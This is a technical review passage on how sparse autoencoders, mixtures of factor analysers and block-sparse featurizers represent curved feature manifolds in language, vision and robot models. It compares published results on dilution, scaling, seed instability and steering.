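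### Three ways to cover a circle

Suppose a feature lies on a circle of radius 1 around the origin of a plane. An SAE could reconstruct the whole circle exactly with four shared latents, pointing east, north, west and south. East and north span the plane, but an SAE's latent strengths cannot be negative, so those two alone reach only a quarter of the circle. With all four, two latents are active at almost every point. Bhalla and colleagues use the term "compact capture" for cases where one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point of the manifold. They count two latents for a circle, which is enough if the SAE's constant vector shifts the circle so that both strengths stay positive.

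In the second arrangement, shattering, the SAE could use 36 narrow latents that point ten degrees apart, each firing only on its own arc. Every point is within five degrees of the nearest latent's direction, so the average squared error is only about 0.0025. In the third arrangement, dilution, latents fire on wider arcs that overlap. Several are active at each point, but no small group covers the circle.

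| | Compact capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents for the circle | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| Arc on which each latent fires | 180° | 10° | 60° |
| Latents active at one point | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Do pairs of latents fire together? | Mostly yes | No | Some do |

All three arrangements can give a low reconstruction error, so the error does not show which one an SAE has learned. The sparsity penalty can even favour shattering. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the shared latents have a loss of 2λ and the narrow ones λ + 0.0025. The narrow latents have the lower loss whenever λ exceeds 0.0025, although they are harder to interpret as one feature.

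Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture follows for a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace if the dictionary contains k latents that span the subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and every two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, where k = 2, all directions must be more than about 70.5 degrees apart. The proof also assumes an idealized encoder that picks latents one at a time. Because the conditions exclude closely spaced latents, the theorem does little to predict which arrangement training will produce.

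### Results on artificial manifolds

To see what training produces, the researchers built data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, with between 3 and 25 active at once. For each manifold, they then measured how well a group of latents could reconstruct its contribution, using no more latents than its subspace has dimensions.

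Such small groups worked best when about four latents were active. With fewer, the SAEs shattered the manifolds and used the same latents for unrelated ones. They diluted the manifolds when many more latents were active, probably because a TopK SAE always activates a fixed number of latents. With 25 active latents and four manifolds, each manifold gets about six latents, although none needs more than four dimensions.

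The optimum of four is surprisingly low, because it leaves only one active latent per manifold, and seven of the eight types of manifold need at least two dimensions. In another measurement, groups of latents with related firing patterns matched the true manifolds most clearly with 8 to 16 active latents, which fits the definition of compact capture better. In either case, the best setting depends on how many manifolds are present at once, which nobody knows for a language model.

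### Dilution in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues next tested nine features in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, including temperature, age, colour, year and weekday. For most features, they wrote sentences that differ mainly in one value, such as a person's age. They trained 25 SAEs of five types, each with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance.

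On average, these SAEs did not capture the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of a manifold's subspace, and individual latents covered different, overlapping parts of the manifold. Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives an example for temperature in its summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, with one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Each latent's description is accurate, but neither description shows that the model represents temperature on a continuous scale.

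Dilution would help explain why single latents often steer poorly. Moving an activation along one latent's direction soon takes it off a curved manifold, whereas a useful intervention would follow the curve. The researchers moved activations in small steps between the average positions for neighbouring values, and the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. This is evidence that these positions affect the model's output, but it does not prove that the model uses a continuous scale, because moving gradually between two separate states can also change probabilities gradually.

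Some of the apparent fragmentation may also reflect the model's representation accurately. If the weekdays are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues conclude, a featurizer should find one latent per day. Among the latents for calendar years, most SAEs had some for the decade and others for the last digit, which fired every ten years. Llama's tokenizer splits 1995 into "199" and "5", so a last-digit latent may just detect the final token. A fair test of fragmentation needs a quantity that the model represents as continuous and that does not follow the spelling of numbers.

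### Finding the groups

To find the latents that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of which latents fire on which activations:

1. Run the SAE on many activations. For each latent i, record sᵢ = 1 if it fires and sᵢ = −1 if it does not.
2. Estimate how strongly each pair of latents depends on each other, given all the other latents.
3. Divide the latents into groups with strong dependencies, using the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks.
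4. Apply PCA to the strengths within each group. Keep groups in which a few directions account for most of the variation, then plot the activations in the space that the group's directions span and read the texts behind them.

Step 2 uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. It gives each firing pattern s the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the second sum covers each pair once. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct dependence between i and j. A coupling of zero means that the two are independent once the states of all other latents are known. For example, latents for "snow" and "wind" may fire together only because a latent for weather reports fires with both. They are then correlated, but their coupling is zero.

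Computing the exact probabilities would require summing over every possible firing pattern, so the researchers instead maximize the pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the couplings predict each latent from all the others. Fitting a coupling for every pair would still be a large computation, because a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs.

The clustering in step 3 ignores the signs of the couplings, so it can group latents whether their couplings are positive or negative. Shared latents tend to fire together and have positive couplings, while narrow latents on different parts of a manifold exclude each other and have negative ones. The average sign within a group therefore indicates the arrangement. It is near 1 for compact capture, near −1 for shattering, and in between for dilution. This indicator is imperfect. In the four-latent circle, east and west never fire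 together, and neither do north and south, so two of the six couplings are negative and the average sign is only about 0.33.

Negative couplings are also hard to interpret. Latents for unrelated topics, such as baseball and organic chemistry, rarely fire together even though they don't belong to one manifold. And if two independent latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens, they fire together on average once per million tokens, so it takes several million tokens to distinguish independence from true exclusion.

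### How well the grouping works

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, the three best for each of colour, weekday and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three features clearly, while the cosine similarity between latent directions did not. Engels and colleagues grouped GPT-2 latents by direction, which may be one reason they found so few interpretable examples among their 1,000 groups. Two latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions even though they describe the same feature. The conditional probability that one latent fires when another does worked about as well as the Ising couplings and takes much less compute. Separating nine latents chosen with labels is also far easier than separating those in a whole dictionary.

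On one SAE with 32,768 latents, the full procedure found separate groups for temperature, colour and political leaning, which the researchers already knew from labelled data. It also found a group they had not looked for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. These examples show that the procedure can work, but the researchers did not report what share of the groups were meaningful. They also did not test the new manifold by intervention.

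In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for simplices, shapes such as triangles in which each corner stands for a state and a point inside stands for a probabilistic mixture of those states. He grouped the 16,384 latents of a Gemma-2-9B SAE by direction and selected 13 promising groups. As a control, which would also be useful here, he divided the same latents into random groups, and only three of these passed the same screening.

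He then tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next token better than the best single latent did. It did for five of the 13 real groups and none of the random ones. This supports the idea that the latents belong together, but not necessarily that they form a simplex. If three latents covered three separate kinds of context, together they would also predict the next token better than any one of them. A stricter test would compare the position with all the latents in the group. The steering results were less convincing, with scores of 0.12 to 0.42 for the eight real groups that qualified for the test and 0.15 to 0.36 for the random groups.

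### When larger SAEs stop finding new features

Covering manifolds with many latents may also leave fewer latents for everything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE's training as a decision about where to spend N latents. If feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of activations and the SAE spends nᵢ latents on it, the total loss is

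Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where Lᵢ is the loss on that feature alone. This formula assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces.

A feature that is simply present or absent needs only one latent. If all features were like this, an SAE with N latents would find the N most common ones. But a manifold can use many latents if each additional one reduces its error a little. If a manifold is present on 10% of tokens and another latent would lower its loss on those tokens by 0.0001, adding that latent lowers the average loss by 0.00001. Using that latent for a new feature that occurs once per million tokens would lower the average by at most 0.000001, so the SAE does better by covering the manifold more finely.

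To find out when this becomes a serious problem, Michaud and colleagues assume power laws. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature is proportional to n^−β. At the best allocation, one more latent must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, which gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the common manifolds take up most of the new latents, and the number of features found grows only as N^(1/γ). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. One manifold is enough to cause this slower growth. In a simulation with one manifold, where every other feature was either present or absent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only three million features.

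### Whether real SAEs have this problem

The answer depends on α and β, which Michaud and colleagues could not measure directly. They estimated β by training SAEs on artificial spheres. When all points were the same distance from the centre, SAEs kept improving slowly as they gained latents, with β at about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The four latents for the circle follow this pattern.

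The researchers consider a varying distance more realistic, because features can be stronger or weaker, and they call this result the best argument against the problem. The result may depend on the type of SAE. The researchers used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and Hindupur and colleagues pointed out that the latents of such SAEs are active on one side of a flat boundary. A boundary that cuts off a ten-degree arc of a circle with radius 0.5 cuts off an arc of about 151 degrees at radius 2, so narrow latents stop being narrow when the distance varies. TopK SAEs choose latents by rank, which need not depend on distance in this way, so the result may not apply to them.

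The researchers estimated α from the firing frequencies of latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs, which fall with rank as power laws with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They concluded that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula these exponents equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative and suggest that there is no problem. Neither estimate is reliable, because latent frequencies differ from feature frequencies if several latents share one manifold.

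They also looked for Gemma Scope latents that point in nearly the same direction, as many latents on one low-dimensional manifold should. Few latents had a near-duplicate. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they inspected, that neighbour never fired. This is evidence against very dense coverage of manifolds, but a circle would need about 26 evenly spaced latents to reach a similarity of 0.97, so the test would miss a circle covered by fewer. Latents that split up a higher-dimensional manifold could also be far apart.

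Bhalla and colleagues show that SAEs use more latents than necessary to represent some manifolds, but they do not measure what share of the dictionary the extra latents take up. That share could be small enough to leave room for rare features. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that whether SAEs miss many features for this reason is still an open question.

### Different latents from different random seeds

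If several sets of latents cover a manifold equally well, training from another random seed may produce a different set. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

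The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing stable latents, even with four times as many removed to compensate for their lower frequency. Delisle and Tan found the opposite for the most influential latents, perhaps because massive activations dominated their SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions to show how instability can arise. Eighty had directions spread over the whole space, and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds all recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because different SAEs found the same plane and divided it differently. Similarly, different loadings can describe the same subspace in an MFA region.

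The evidence from GPT-2 is less specific. The unstable latents together occupy a subspace with an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768 (compared with about 620 for stable ones), which is far too large to be one curved feature. The best-fitting subspace from one seed also describes the unstable latents from another seed well, but large subspaces overlap heavily by chance. On average, a random 450-dimensional subspace contains 59% of a vector's squared length. These results are compatible with many small manifolds that each SAE divides differently, but they do not identify any.

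Bhalla and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a comparison of different types of SAE. The latent directions matched poorly, but the latents' activity on points from a known manifold matched well. A group of latents may therefore be reproducible even if the individual latents are not. A good test of the procedure would be to repeat the grouping on SAEs trained from several seeds and keep only the manifolds that recur.

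The share of unstable latents also varies. It was only 0.5–4% in Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 16,384 latents, but 47% in one larger SAE for a Pythia model. In GPT-2, ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed activations less accurately. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents remained unstable after ten billion tokens.

### Regrouping latents or fitting a local model

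Regrouping is attractive when a good SAE already exists, because it reuses the SAE's training and the latents' published descriptions. It also allows one activation to involve several manifolds, so a group for temperature can be active together with a group for the language of the text. In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues argue that a featurizer built from points cannot separate such combinations, an objection that also applies to MFA.

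Regrouping is limited to what the SAE has learned, and Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround. Dilution is the hardest arrangement to regroup because its mixed couplings do not form clear clusters, and it is also the arrangement they found in practice. If a latent helps represent two manifolds, assigning it to one group leaves the other incomplete.

In an MFA, a flat patch of a manifold is already one unit. A curved manifold may still span many regions, but grouping them is easier in one respect, because neighbouring patches lie close together in activation space. But distance alone is not enough to group them, since most neighbouring regions in the test by Shafran and colleagues had different themes.

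No published experiment appears to compare regrouping SAE latents with fitting an MFA on the same manifolds. One could take the temperature sentences, find the relevant group of latents and the relevant MFA regions without using the labels, and test how well each predicts the temperature in new sentences. Both should use the same number of coordinates, and one should also intervene on those coordinates to check whether the temperature the model describes changes. Until such results exist, regrouping is a way to look for candidate manifolds that takes little compute in a model with public SAEs, and fitting an MFA is a reasonable next step if the groups are unclear.

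Another possibility is to build the grouping into the featurizer. Goodfire does not consider regrouping the most efficient approach and is developing new architectures. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes an attempt to recover manifolds from trained SAEs in vision models. The team later turned to the block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues, which learn groups of directions during training.

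## Activations that are sums of several features

The main objection to MFA is that it assumes a single region generated each activation, when an activation may be a sum of several features. Responsibilities measure only uncertainty about which region that was, so they cannot show that several features are present at once. For example, if a weekday region and a French region each have a responsibility of 0.5 for the word "Monday" in a French text, then under MFA one or the other generated the activation, with equal probability.

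### Averaging and adding

Suppose an activation has four coordinates. One feature occupies the first two, another occupies the last two, and x = (1, 0, 0, 1) contains both. An MFA has one region per feature, with its centroid at the origin and its loadings along that feature's coordinates. Ignoring the slight shrinkage of the latent coordinates towards zero, one region reconstructs x as (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other as (0, 0, 0, 1). If the first has responsibility r, the MFA's reconstruction and its squared error are

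x̂ = (r, 0, 0, 1 − r)

‖x − x̂‖² = (1 − r)² + r²

The error is smallest at r = 0.5, where it is 0.5. If one region has almost all the responsibility, as usually happens in thousands of dimensions, the error is close to 1, which is half the squared length of x. Adding the two reconstructions gives x exactly. No choice of responsibilities can do so, because a weighted average of the two reconstructions always lies between them, and x does not.

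Giving every combination of features its own region would avoid the error, but it would take far too many regions, as in the comparison with NDM. If four of 128 features are present at a time, there are 10,668,000 possible combinations, about 333 times the number of regions in the largest MFAs by Shafran and colleagues. Even an MFA with enough regions would be hard to interpret, because each feature would be spread across 333,375 regions and nothing in the model would connect them.

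### A model of sums

Block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) start from the assumption that activations are sums. Fel and colleagues, who introduced them, use the model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, where an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds. They add the assumption that every manifold lies in a subspace of at most b dimensions, which gives the sparse sum of subspaces that Engels and colleagues proposed for the weekdays:

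x = Σ Vᵢfᵢ + noise

The b columns of Vᵢ form a block, and fᵢ gives the position within it, or is zero if the block is inactive. MFA is like the case where exactly one block is active, except that its regions also have centroids.

Fel and colleagues derive the right penalty for this model from a simple prior. Each block is inactive with a fixed probability, and the position of an active block is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball around the origin. For a fixed dictionary, the most probable explanation of x then minimizes

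½‖x − Σ Vᵢfᵢ‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

Activating a block adds a fixed penalty, λ, regardless of the position within the block. The penalty is larger for rarer features and noisier data. Its value also depends on the unit of length, because the derivation compares the probability of an exact zero with a probability density. The form of the penalty therefore matters more than the formula for λ.

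Many SAEs instead penalize the sum of the latents' strengths, which can favor splitting a feature. For example, on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between two perpendicular latents requires a strength of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41, while a single latent pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. Adding latents at intermediate angles can therefore lower the penalty, even when the existing ones already reconstruct the circle perfectly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves this for features of any dimension above one, but the proof does not cover TopK SAEs. A penalty on the length of fᵢ does not favor splitting, because that length is 1 everywhere on the circle.

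### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is infeasible for a large dictionary, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations. All of them reconstruct x as a sum of block contributions and learn by minimizing the squared error. They differ in how they compute the coordinates fᵢ:

- The Vanilla BSF learns an encoder and a decoder separately, as most SAEs do, and keeps the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors.
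- The Grassmannian BSF also keeps the k longest, but the directions within each block must be perpendicular unit vectors. Its encoder is the transposed decoder multiplied by a single learned number.
- The Group Lasso BSF has a separate encoder and a threshold θ for each block. It sets a block to zero if its coordinate vector is shorter than θ, and shortens it by θ otherwise. The number of active blocks can therefore vary between activations.

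Suppose the encoder gives three blocks the coordinates (0.6, −0.8), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.9). Their lengths are 1, 0.71 and 0.90, so a BSF with k = 2 keeps the first and third. A TopK SAE that kept the two largest of the same six numbers would keep 0.9 and 0.7, and lose the first block, which is the strongest feature.

The example also shows why BSFs allow negative coordinates. With a ReLU, a two-dimensional block would reach only a quarter of a circle, as two SAE latents do. Selecting by length also has the advantage that the length stays the same if the axes within a block rotate. Single axes have no fixed meaning, as with the loadings of an MFA region. Fel and colleagues therefore use the length of fᵢ to see how strongly the feature is present, and then apply PCA to the block's contributions to see how the feature varies.

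### A test with known features

Fel and colleagues compared the methods on artificial activations. They created 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them line segments and half shapes such as circles, disks, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They centred every feature at the origin and scaled all features to the same average size. They then made each activation by adding four random features, without noise. The training set had 300,000 activations, so at least 97% of the possible sets of four features never occurred in it.

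For each feature, they found the block that best predicted when the feature was present, then measured the share of variance in the feature's true contribution that this block reproduced (R²). For the SAE, they used as many latents as the feature's subspace has dimensions. They reported each method's results at its best settings.

| Featurizer | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 |
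| Three BSFs | 0.93–0.97 |
| MFA, decoded additively | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, modified | 0.85 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA | 0.38 |

MFA did worst, and its overall reconstruction explained only about 47% of the variance, roughly what two of the four features contribute. To find out whether it had learned the wrong subspaces or only combined them wrongly, the researchers kept the learned loadings, chose the few subspaces that best fitted each activation, and computed the coordinates in all of them jointly by least squares. This additive decoding raised R² from 0.38 to 0.88, which suggests that the MFA had found most of the subspaces. However, the procedure includes an optional round of further training with block selection, which could have improved the subspaces and contributed to the gain. Additive decoding also gives up the probability model, so the fitted MFA's responsibilities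 and density no longer describe how the parts combine.

SMixAE, which Francel proposed for language models in 2026, lies between an SAE and a BSF. Its encoder applies a linear map and a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, and divides the result among many small networks called experts. Each expert compresses its share to a few coordinates. SMixAE keeps the experts with the longest coordinate vectors and adds their outputs, so it models each activation as a sum. However, the leaky ReLU distorts negative coordinates, and SMixAE chooses experts for a whole batch of activations at once, so some activations get more experts than others. Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU and chose a fixed number of experts for each activation, which raised R² from 0.71 to 0.85.

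These scores come from data built as sums of features, so they are not evidence that real activations are sums. The data match the BSFs' assumptions exactly, much as the clusters in the tests by Hindupur and colleagues suited SpaDE. An MFA's centroids are also nearly useless on these data. Every feature averages to zero, so every set of four features has the same average, and the MFA can distinguish the sets only by their loadings.

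### Features that split across blocks

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Jerpelea and Ananthram, repeats the test on similar data with less favourable results. They compared the Grassmannian BSF, with 256 three-dimensional blocks, with an SAE that had the same number of parameters. They tested the SAE both as it was and after two methods had grouped its latents by their firing statistics. They also created a second data set in which some features tended to occur together.

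| Featurizer | R², independent features | R², correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no grouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping closed about 70% of the gap between the SAE and the BSF when features were independent, and 56% when they were correlated. It does worse on correlated features because it relies on which latents fire together, and correlation makes latents for different features fire together too.

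The BSF's score of 0.77 is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported. The reason is unclear, but part of it may be that Fel and colleagues searched for the best settings of each method. Jerpelea and Ananthram traced much of the lost score to features that had split across two blocks. They trained ten BSFs that differed only in their random seed. Each segment, sphere, helix and torus almost always ended up in a single block, while other shapes split under some seeds. Every feature fitted into one block under at least one seed, so it was possible to recover each of them.

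Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent the splits. Allowing more active blocks made them worse, and with eight active blocks for four features, every feature split. When Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 split pairs through training, the two blocks in each pair began to respond to the same feature at about the same time. Their subspaces first became more similar, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. The researchers suspect that each block learns most from the activations on which it fires, which reinforces its differences from the other, but they say they do not fully understand the process.

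Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the BSF selects blocks:

1. Go through the blocks from the longest coordinate vector to the shortest, accepting each block unless its subspace overlaps noticeably with that of a block already accepted.
2. If there is such an overlap, skip the new block and record a win for the accepted one. Stop after accepting k blocks.
3. If the overlap between two blocks later becomes large, let the one with more wins exclude the other permanently.

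Two blocks that share a feature can no longer fire together, so each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature alone. Their subspaces then converge until the last rule removes one of them. The tournament starts only after about 16 passes over the data, because many blocks that overlap early in training later settle on different features. On the correlated data, the tournament raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%.

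If language models store many features in overlapping subspaces, the rule could prevent two different features that overlap enough from ever being active together, even when both are present in the text. Jerpelea and Ananthram argue that blocks for different features develop separately and soon stop competing, but their data had only as many features as dimensions.

Blocks can also merge separate features: a three-dimensional block sometimes held up to three of the line segments, each of which is a one-dimensional feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried dictionaries with blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but none of their four selection rules matched the features to blocks of the right size. Once a feature was in the wrong block, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time, so gradient descent left it there. This matters for language models because nobody knows how many of their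 features are one-dimensional.

Labels can reduce the splitting. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) used object outlines in photographs to initialize and train a BSF on the vision model DINOv3. They tested it on kinds of object whose labels they had left out of training. For each kind, they chose the group of directions that detected it best, with a false-positive rate of about 5%. That group found 66.1% of the images containing the object, compared with 59.2% for a BSF that used the same labels in a simpler way. In both cases, a single group missed at least a third of these images.

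### Description length and the size of a block

When the true features were unknown, Fel and colleagues compared BSFs and SAEs by description length, which also gave the earlier rough test for K. Blocks have an advantage on this measure because identifying one block specifies several directions. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three dimensions, an SAE with the same number of vectors and active coordinates has 48 active latents out of 24,576, and identifying them takes about 497 bits. The SAE may still do better overall if being able to combine any latents reduces its reconstruction error enough.

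They chose the accuracy by rounding DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely. Linear classifiers for objects and image segments worked about as well as before until 20% of the variance was lost, but depth estimation got worse after a loss of only about 10%. At a 20% loss, the Grassmannian BSF needed fewer bits than an SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried.

However, that comparison gives the SAE as many latents as the BSF has blocks, and as many active latents as the BSF has active blocks. A BSF with three-dimensional blocks therefore has three times as many vectors and active coordinates as the SAE. Identifying the active blocks or latents takes the same number of bits, so the BSF's saving must come from better reconstruction. For a BSF with 8,192 four-dimensional blocks and 16 active, a closer match would be an SAE with 32,768 latents and 64 active, which they also trained.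 The result also depends on the BSF's design, since the best block sizes for the Vanilla BSF include one, and a BSF with blocks of size one is an SAE.

The stable rank of a block is the total variance of its coordinates divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary most. This stricter measure of block dimension averaged between two and four in DINOv3.

A single property can raise a block's stable rank above one, so a typical visual concept may have fewer than two to four independent properties. The researchers also trained a BSF on InceptionV1, an older image classifier with well-known neurons that detect curves at particular angles. A single 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every angle, whereas each neuron or SAE latent covered only a narrow range. As a curve made one full turn, the block's contribution went around one circle once, a second circle twice and a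 third circle three times. These circles held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If the variance of each circle divides evenly between its two directions, the block's stable rank is about 3.4, even though the curve's angle is a single number.

The extra circles were not an artefact of the BSF. When the researchers gave the same block an artificial input containing only the first circle and random noise, each of the other circles accounted for just 0.04% of the variance.

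### Results on vision, robot and language models

The tests of BSFs on real models by Fel and colleagues, Jerpelea and Ananthram, and Chang and Krutsylo all use models that process or generate images. To find blocks in DINOv3 that respond to lighting, Fel and colleagues rendered 12 objects with the sun in different positions. The strength of one block followed the brightness of the scene for all 12. They also set the coordinates of one block in the image generator SDXL, which changed the shape of a pretzel without turning it into something else. These examples are persuasive, but the researchers selected them from large dictionaries. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features in DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model, were split over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

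*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares BSFs and SAEs on a model closer to language, MolmoAct2, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Both types of featurizer learned from the same 52 million activations, including those for text. In 16-dimensional blocks, the average stable rank was about 5.3, so the range of two to four found in DINOv3 does not hold for every model.

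In the steering test, the researchers instructed the robot to pick up one of two objects and changed as few features as possible to make it reach for the other. The table shows how many features they changed and what share of the effect of swapping the full activations those changes reproduced in new scenes. Each block has three coordinates.

| Activations changed | BSF blocks (coordinates) | Effect, BSF | SAE latents | Effect, SAE |
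|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name in the instruction | 2.15 (6.45) | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Camera image | 20.40 (61.20) | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Token from which the model reads the action | 1.00 (3.00) | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The BSF needed fewer features in two of the three cases, but more coordinates in all three. The two methods had almost the same effect on the object's name, which was the only text in this test. Removing a single block changed the robot's predicted movement more than removing a single latent, even in a comparison that removed 7 blocks or 21 latents in total. Blocks therefore seem convenient units to intervene on, but this test does not show that they steer better than an equal number of separately chosen directions.

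The most direct evidence from language models comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who trained a featurizer called SASA on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. Like a BSF, SASA selects whole groups of directions. It also penalizes unnecessary dimensions in each group, which is another way to handle features of different sizes. In both models, SASA had less absorption than SAEs. Absorption is a failure in which a latent for a general property stops firing because a latent for a more specific one fires instead. In GPT-2, with equal budgets, SASA also identified members of concept families more accurately from a few coordinates, but it reconstructed activations less well.

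Their main example is the months of the year in Mistral-7B. They selected 8 SASA groups and 77 SAE latents that responded to month names. The two strongest groups accounted for 67% of the total length of the groups' contributions, while the 12 strongest latents accounted for 28% of the latents' total strength. Some of this difference would appear even if all groups and all latents contributed equally, because 2 of 8 groups would account for 25% and 12 of 77 latents for 16%. The stronger evidence is that the average positions of the 12 months formed a complete ring in calendar order within a single group.

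So blocks can hold a curved feature of a language model together, but it is less certain that they suit language in general. Fel and colleagues suspect that applying block sparsity directly to language would be a mismatch, as SAEs are for sums of manifolds. They expect other designs to work better where features form hierarchies, overlap or develop over time. In a blog post about the same work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun write that block sparsity is "unlikely to be the right prior everywhere".

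### Why MFA can still work on language models

MFA scored lowest on the artificial sums but did better than public SAEs in most of the localization and steering tests by Shafran and colleagues. No published experiment appears to explain the difference, so the explanations below are inferred from how the tests work.

The artificial data make all features equally large and all combinations equally likely. A language model probably meets neither condition. If the identity of the token accounts for most of the distance between activations, the regions can correspond to tokens, while the loadings and the noise account for the weaker features. The regions for single words such as "National" and "developing" fit this explanation. Some combinations also occur in text far more often than others. French legal prose, for example, is much more common than French baseball commentary, so a few thousand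 regions may cover most of what occurs. The MFA would then describe typical activations well but fail on unusual combinations, which contribute little to an average score.

The language benchmarks are also less demanding than the artificial test, which requires recovering each feature's contribution separately. Steering towards a region requires only a typical activation for a theme, even if the centroid combines a subject with a style. For the interpretability fraction, any accurate description of a region counts, including one that describes a combination.

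RAVEL is an exception because it requires a method to change one attribute of a city without changing the others, but the city largely determines all of them. A harder test would combine variables that are independent of each other. One could write sentences with every combination of seven weekdays, several languages and several subjects, and leave some combinations out of training. If activations are sums, a BSF should be able to change the weekday in the held-out combinations, while an MFA should do much worse on these than on the combinations used in training. If the MFA did equally well on both, the objection would matter less in practice.

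Gupta and colleagues found that a change of context shifts all seven weekdays together, as we would expect if activations are sums of features. In an MFA, this shift could move the same weekday into a different region in each context.

Another test that would take little compute is to decode an existing MFA of a language model additively, as Fel and colleagues did on the artificial data. One would subtract the average of all activations from every centroid, add up the regions' contributions, and then add the average back so that it is counted only once. If reconstruction and localization improved greatly on held-out text, the regions would contain reusable parts of a sum. If they hardly improved, either one region would already be enough for most activations or the loadings would be too specific to their regions to combine.
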